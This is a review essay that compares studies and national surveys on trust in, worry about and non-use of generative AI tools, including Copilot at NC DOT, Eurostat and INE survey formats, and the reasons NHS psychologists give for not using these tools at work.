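*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) is a study of employees at North Carolina's Department of Transportation, which gave them Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, inside programs they already used, such as Word and Outlook. About half had little or no experience with ChatGPT, so the study is especially relevant to beginners. After eight weeks, the employees found Copilot less useful than they had expected, but their trust in it and their intention to use it hardly changed.

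Fewer employees were worried about accuracy and privacy than before, but more were worried about jobs and skills. Experience with Copilot may not be the only reason for these changes. Before getting access, employees had to complete one to two hours of training, which covered data privacy. They also had to keep confidential information out of Copilot and have a person check its output. Someone using ChatGPT alone at home has no such training or rules.

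Shoghli and colleagues also sorted the employees into three groups by their initial answers. Of the 35 sceptics, 40 percent moved into the middle group, while 68 percent of the 19 most enthusiastic employees became less enthusiastic. Some of this movement may have occurred because people who give extreme answers once tend to give more moderate ones the next time, even if nothing has changed. Still, most sceptics stayed sceptical after eight weeks of training and practice.

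The employees' use of Copilot for writing messages and summarising remained fairly steady, but they used it less for charts, data and presentations. Some may have stopped using it for tasks where it disappointed them but kept using it for others.

Zhang (2026), in *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed students at three Chinese universities every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. Usefulness and trust both fell in the first six months. By the end, usefulness had regained less than half of what it had lost, while trust finished slightly above where it began. If the survey had ended after a year, it would have shown a fall in trust, as Polyportis's survey of Dutch students did. The Dutch students' trust might also have recovered if Polyportis had surveyed them for longer.

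Worry about accuracy and privacy fell with each survey, from 6.08 to 4.02. Worry about ethical issues such as bias and cheating fell from 5.36 to 4.17, then rose again to 5.28. People may therefore get used to a tool's faults more easily than to the idea that using it is unfair.

Students who trusted AI more in the first survey were more willing to continue using it 18 months later (β = 0.400). But the analysis didn't control for their initial willingness, so it doesn't show that early trust made them more willing over time. Trust and worry also both fell during the first year, which is puzzling because they were measured with nearly opposite statements. The trust measure covers whether the content is reliable, and the worry measure includes doubt that it is accurate.

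All 524 students completed all four surveys, which is so rare over 18 months that the results call for caution. About 81 percent of the students were women, and 96 percent studied humanities or social sciences, so the results may not apply to other students. They also may not hold for ChatGPT, because the students used AI language models in general, in a country where Chinese models such as DeepSeek are popular.

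Averages can also hide opposite changes in individual people's trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked students whether their trust had risen or fallen. After first use, 49.3 percent reported a rise and 16.9 percent a fall. After longer use, 39.4 percent reported a rise and 36.6 percent a fall. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 71 students, but they suggest that a good first impression often doesn't last.

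### People who cut back or quit

The studies that follow people over time provide little evidence about quitting. The Dutch study's use scale doesn't distinguish students who stopped using ChatGPT from those who mildly disagreed with statements about using it. The American employees had only eight weeks to try a tool they had just received.

A survey by Future, the publisher that owns the technology site TechRadar, offers some clues about why people stop using chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, heavy daily use had fallen 31 percent in a year. People who avoided AI mentioned privacy, a preference for dealing with humans and fear of becoming dependent. The preference for humans could include finding chatbots creepy, or it could simply mean liking people's company. The survey doesn't seem to have questioned the same people twice, so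 the fall in use may partly reflect different respondents.

Some people quit ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to how it works. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that uninstalls rose by more than 295 percent in March 2026 after OpenAI made a deal with the US government. Some former users urged others to switch to Claude, a rival chatbot, and some people became wary of language models altogether. Someone who deletes ChatGPT in protest might still find it very useful, trust its answers and feel no unease, so none of the acceptance models described so far would have predicted that decision.

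OpenAI has much of the information needed to study quitting. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, uses a record of how many messages each consumer user sent on each day since ChatGPT's launch. With such records, researchers can see when people stop and whether they come back, without relying on memory, but they can't see why. To find out, they could ask a random sample of new users in their first week about trust, creepiness, anxiety and usefulness and, with their permission, compare the answers with their use over the following year. The survey would have to come first, because people who have already quit may remember ChatGPT as worse than they found it at the time.

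## Do different surveys find the same barriers?

Surveys of the general public agree that the most common reason is lack of need or interest. They disagree about privacy and lack of skill, mainly because their questions differ. Students, teachers and health workers often give reasons that none of these surveys lists.

### One reason or several

Eurostat reports only each non-user's main reason. Spain's statistics office, INE (2025), collected the Spanish data by phone and online between 31 March and 13 July 2025, with a planned sample of 26,862 homes. INE's table has the same five answers, but its percentages add up to 207, so INE must have counted several reasons per person, about two on average.

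| Reason for not using generative AI | EU: main reason, % of non-users | Spain: any reason, % of non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No need | 64% | 67.1% |
| Privacy, security or safety | 7% | 43.8% |
| Didn't know how to use the tools | 14% | 43.4% |
| Didn't know the tools existed | 9% | 24.7% |
| Other reasons | about 6% | 27.8% |

The figures for "no need" are almost the same, but the Spanish figure for privacy is six times the European one. A retired man who has no use for ChatGPT and wouldn't trust it with his medical letters would give both reasons if a survey allowed several. If it allowed only one, he would say he doesn't need it, and his worry about privacy wouldn't be recorded.

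Spaniards may also worry more about privacy than other Europeans, but that can't plausibly explain the whole gap. INE's table covers 21.7 million non-users, and 43.8 percent of them is 9.5 million people. In Eurostat's figures, the EU has roughly 200 million non-users aged 16 to 74, and 7 percent of them is 14 million. Spain has about a tenth of the EU's non-users, but if the format made no difference, it would have about two-thirds of those who stay away mainly because of privacy.

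The same calculation is less conclusive for the other reasons. Spain would have about a third of the Europeans who mainly didn't know how to use the tools, and about 30 percent of those who didn't know the tools existed. A real difference between countries is more plausible in these two cases.

Pew's American survey also suggests that the question format matters more than the country. Like the Spanish survey, it allowed several reasons, and its figure for privacy, 54 percent, is much closer to Spain's than to the EU's.

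Comparing Spain's two sets of responses would answer this question precisely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2182* (2024) requires every member state to collect one main reason from each non-user, so Spain should have both sets.

Surveys that ask for one reason can't show worries that might matter if the main obstacle went away, while surveys that allow several make it easy to add a reason that had little influence. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, 12.8 percent of non-users with a doctorate in Spain said they hadn't known that generative AI tools existed. Some of them may have meant that they didn't know particular tools.

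*Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024), a presentation by a Eurostat official, explains why the European survey asks people to give only one reason. EU law limits the whole survey to 139 variables, and three questions on AI had to fit within that limit along with everything else.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) reports a lower figure for "no need", 39 percent instead of 64 percent. Both Eurostat figures come from the same answers, but 39 percent is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, while 64 percent is a share of the non-users who were asked the question.

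The regulation limits the question to people who had been online in the previous three months but hadn't used generative AI. In Ireland's version, the CSO's *ICT Household Survey 2025* (2025), people who hadn't been online recently skipped all the questions on generative AI.

In the EU, 94 percent of people had been online and 33 percent had used generative AI, which leaves 61 percent. Dividing 39 by 61 gives 64 percent. The other reasons convert in the same way:

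| Main reason | % of everyone aged 16–74 | % of non-users who got the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No need | 39% | 64% |
| Didn't know how to use the tools | 8% | 14% |
| Didn't know the tools existed | 5% | 9% |
| Privacy, security or safety | 4% | 7% |

The correct figures are the published 39 percent for "no need" and 4 percent, not 5, for privacy. Multiplying 64 percent by the full 67 percent of Europeans who hadn't used the tools gives 43 percent for "no need", which is too high because the 67 percent includes the 6 percent who hadn't been online.

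The two bases are easy to mix up. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, gives 39 percent as the share "among those who haven't yet used" the tools, but its four percentages add up to only 56, which would leave 44 percent of non-users with some other reason.

The wider base also distorts comparisons between countries, because the published share depends on how many people don't use the tools as well as on why they don't. Eurostat highlights Poland (54 percent) and Germany (49 percent) as places where lack of need is especially common. But suppose everyone in two countries is online and 64 percent of non-users in both see no need for the tools. If 20 percent of people use them in one country and 50 percent in the other, the published shares will be 51 percent and 32 percent.

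Surveys also define non-users differently. *La inteligencia artificial entra en lo cotidiano* (2026), a survey by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, found that only 21 percent of people aged 18 to 75 had never used any of the AI tools it listed. INE's 21.7 million non-users are more than half of Spaniards of about that age. Funcas surveyed 1,201 members of an online panel in November and December 2025, several months after INE's survey, so it missed people who are never online and included some who had only just started using AI. It also counted anyone who had ever tried a tool as a user. Forty-four percent of its respondents used AI at least weekly, so about 35 percent had tried it but used it less often or not at all. Another survey could count many of them as non-users.

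### Privacy and skill among Spanish non-users

Because INE breaks its answers down by education and work, the table can also show whether different people have different reasons.

| Spanish non-users | No need | Didn't know how | Privacy, security or protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than primary education | 56.2% | 58.9% | 22.7% |
| Upper secondary education | 68.0% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
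| Doctorate | 75.9% | 33.1% | 39.8% |
| Students | 73.3% | 23.4% | 40.1% |
| Employed people | 67.9% | 40.1% | 42.2% |
| Pensioners | 67.3% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| IT workers | 75.5% | 16.7% | 41.7% |

(INE's English table appears to have swapped the labels for IT workers and other workers, since it lists 11.8 million IT workers. The figures here are for the group of 160,507.)

The share of people who don't know how to use the tools ranges from 17 percent among IT workers to 59 percent among people without primary education. Between 40 and 48 percent worry about privacy in every group in the table except the least educated. IT workers who don't use generative AI presumably understand it better than most people, yet they mention privacy about as often as other employed people. Lessons in using ChatGPT may therefore do little to reduce this worry.

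The least educated may mention privacy less often because many of them know little about the tools. Forty-four percent said they hadn't known that such tools existed.

### Do non-users worry more than users?

In two studies of health information and health care, users and non-users answered similar questions, so the results show which worries are more common among non-users.

*Comparing Perceptions of ChatGPT Use in Health Attitude Contexts* (Al Suwaidan, Althumairi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 194 ChatGPT users and 61 non-users in Saudi Arabia between November 2023 and February 2024. All the non-users had heard of ChatGPT. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 study, compared health professionals who regularly used generative AI with those who didn't.

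| Worry | Study | Users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT gives misleading information | Saudi Arabia | 35.1% | 39.4% |
| Security risks | Saudi Arabia | 56.2% | 63.9% |
| Privacy risks | Saudi Arabia | 54.7% | 59.0% |
| Factual errors or hallucinations | Health professionals | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Patient confidentiality | Health professionals | 30.4% | 65.7% |
| Insufficient training | Health professionals | 33.9% | 62.9% |
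| Legal liability | Health professionals | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Worry about wrong answers was about equally common among users and non-users in both studies. The gaps in the Saudi study could all be due to chance, since with only 61 non-users a gap would have to be about 14 points to be convincing. Among health professionals, errors were the most common concern in both groups, but confidentiality, training and liability worried non-users about twice as often as users.

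Accuracy may still matter. The health professionals who used AI scored about one standard deviation higher on a trust scale than those who didn't, but their average trust in its accuracy was only 44.4 out of 100. Almost anyone who knows about hallucinations will agree that errors are a concern, so a yes-or-no question can miss large differences in how much people trust the answers.

Al Suwaidan and colleagues call security the major barrier for non-users, but they asked only whether non-users thought ChatGPT had security risks, not whether those risks kept them from using it. Sixty-nine percent of the non-users found technology like ChatGPT attractive and fun, and 59 percent were keen to learn about new technologies.

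The study gave non-users a higher perceived-risk score than users, 9.4 compared with 8.4, but adding up the published answers shows that the two scores contain different statements. The non-users' score even counts confidence in ChatGPT's reliability as a risk. On the three risk statements that both groups rated, the averages were 7.8 and 7.1 out of 12. The non-users' "anxiety" score matches the sum of two statements about relying on ChatGPT for health decisions and visiting a physician less often. Neither is about fear, so the study can't show whether anxiety keeps people from using ChatGPT.

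### Psychologists who use ChatGPT at home but not at work

Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, surveyed 201 psychology staff and trainees in Britain's National Health Service between March and July 2025. Eighty-three never used generative AI in their clinical work, but only 28 never used it in their personal lives. At least 55 of those 83, about two-thirds, must therefore have used it in their personal lives. They avoided it in their clinical work even though they weren't afraid of computers or unaware that ChatGPT existed.

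Pye and colleagues also asked an open question about reasons for not using generative AI in clinical work. The 146 people who answered gave these kinds of reasons, often more than one:

- ethical concerns, almost always including confidentiality: 70 people (48 percent)
- threat to professional identity: 36 (25 percent)
- lack of trust: 36 (25 percent), of whom 28 mentioned inaccurate or invented output
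- lack of experience or knowledge: 34 (23 percent)
- rules, access and guidance: 31 (21 percent)
- lack of usefulness: 26 (18 percent)
- general discomfort: 11 (8 percent)
- other people's opinions: 6 (4 percent)

Threat to professional identity is the feeling that a tool undermines what makes someone good at their job. Some staff feared losing skills such as clinical judgement, some thought AI would damage the human side of therapy, and others felt that using it would be cheating. None of the four barriers covers this. Someone may trust ChatGPT to write a good report but still want to write it themselves, because writing is how they think about the patient.

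Lack of usefulness came sixth on this list, while lack of need or interest ranks first in surveys of the public. One explanation is that psychologists write a lot of letters and notes, so they have obvious uses for ChatGPT. Many of the people asked also used it a little already. At least 63 of the 146 had used it in clinical work and had presumably found some use for it.

The results of the same survey look very different when Pye and colleagues analyse them with an acceptance model. Usefulness was by far the strongest predictor of intention to use generative AI (β between 0.67 and 0.69). The β was −0.20 for feeling that one's professional abilities were under threat and −0.16 for feeling that AI threatened one's sense of self. Adding either feeling to the model raised the explained variation in intention only from 78.3 to 78.7 percent. With both in the model, neither was reliably linked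 to intention, because they overlap so much.

The model had no measure of confidentiality, the reason people gave most often in their own words. Its questions about intention also asked people to assume that they had access and permission, which excluded workplace rules as a barrier. A reason can therefore be common in open answers and barely show up in the model without either result being wrong. The 201 participants chose to take part and averaged 32 years old, so older psychologists might give different reasons.

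### Students, teachers and older people

Almost every group worries about wrong answers, but their other worries differ. Students often worry more about ChatGPT's effect on them than about its mistakes. In *Attitudes and Usage of ChatGPT Among Medical and Paramedical Students in Iran*, concern about losing critical thinking averaged 3.38 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.07 for reliability and 3.00 for data security. Alam and colleagues found a similar order among students in the United Arab Emirates, where about 67 percent feared not developing their critical thinking, slightly more than were concerned about reliability. Most also said they worried about privacy, security, originality and university rules. Nearly all worries can look important when people rate each one separately.

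Some students do stop using ChatGPT because of its errors. All 15 students interviewed for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* had seen it give outdated or made-up answers, and eight mentioned invented references. One had stopped using it because "I don't want to be learning the wrong things". Others avoided it only when learning the basics of a topic. Similarly, some of the Greek students preferred to ask about things they already knew.

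*A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* (2025), which covers 243 studies, finds that teachers are generally more cautious than students. Teachers worry more about cheating and about whether the content is genuine and helps students learn. In other fields, the review describes employees who fear being replaced or having outdated skills, and art and design students who worry about originality. Some designers use the tools on and off because of privacy worries and false output.

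These barriers recur in the literature, but the list depends partly on what researchers choose to study. Half of the 243 studies were about education, only 9 percent were about health care, and roughly 74 percent were about text tools such as ChatGPT. The review combines results on trust, self-efficacy, perceived risk and several other predictors of intention to use AI tools, but not on creepiness or output control. It also criticises the standard acceptance models for neglecting feelings such as anxiety. Perceived risk had a very weak average link to intention (β = −0.07), perhaps partly because "risk" can mean a leaked password, a wrong diagnosis or a lost job.

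In *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a British study, older people who had never used generative AI mentioned security and accuracy among their reasons, as did those who had stopped using it or disliked it. Participants with dementia or mild cognitive impairment were less confident about phrasing questions (an average of 3.23, against 3.86 for healthy older adults). This is one of the few signs that trouble getting the right output may hold some groups back more than others.

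One older American interviewed by Choudhry and colleagues wanted to know who was creating AI and whether they had "a motive other than just information for me". This is close to the explanation that creepiness comes from uncertainty about intentions, though the suspicion was about the companies rather than the chatbot's human-like manner. Durosini and colleagues found that seven of their 74 Italian participants described a feeling of strangeness about ChatGPT, four of them because they were uncertain about it. Ten were anxious about the progress of AI, and six were worried, for example about its future uses.

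Clinicians have another reason to care about errors, because a false sentence in a patient's notes may mislead the next clinician who reads them. Participants in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* pointed out that AI-written notes could add, leave out or distort what a patient had said.

### Where the methods agree

The table shows three kinds of evidence for each barrier and includes lack of need and privacy for comparison. "Population surveys" are those by Pew, Eurostat and INE.

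| Barrier | Do population surveys offer it as a reason? | What they find | Acceptance models | Interviews and open questions | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | Only Pew | A major reason for 45% of US non-users | Distrust goes with lower intention | Very common; a few people stopped | Good on the worry, poor on whether it stops people |
| Difficulty controlling output | No | Never asked | Part of ease of use, not separate | Frustrates some users | Too little evidence |
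| Technology anxiety | No | Never asked | Weak link | Few mention it | Fair, but the most anxious may not take part |
| AI anxiety | No | Never asked as a reason | Weak or no link | Common, even among users | Good: widespread but a weak barrier |
| Creepiness | No | Never asked | Goes with less use among users | A few mention strangeness | Partial, with little on non-users |
| Lack of need or interest | All three | The most common reason | Usefulness is among the strongest predictors | Less common among health staff | Good for the general public |
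| Privacy | All three | 7% as main reason, 44–54% when people can give several | Moderate link to adoption | The top reason among NHS psychologists | Good on the worry, poor on its importance |

A barrier that a survey didn't ask about can be mistaken for a rare one. In Pew's survey, 3 percent cited other people's judgement, which is evidence that this barrier is rare, at least among people willing to admit it. But no population survey asked whether ChatGPT was creepy, so these surveys don't show how many people are put off by creepiness.

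Spain's figure for "other reasons" gives a rough idea of how much the lists may miss. In Spain, 27.8 percent of non-users, or about 6 million people, chose that answer, compared with about 6 percent in the EU, where people could give only one reason. Neither figure is a firm upper limit, because some people put off by a barrier missing from the list may have chosen another answer.

Future European surveys may fill some of the gaps. Attwenger's ideas for new questions include trust in AI, job losses, and whether people have to step in to get the result they want, which is very close to output control. The list doesn't mention creepiness, but it does include a broad question about "concerns" that could cover it.
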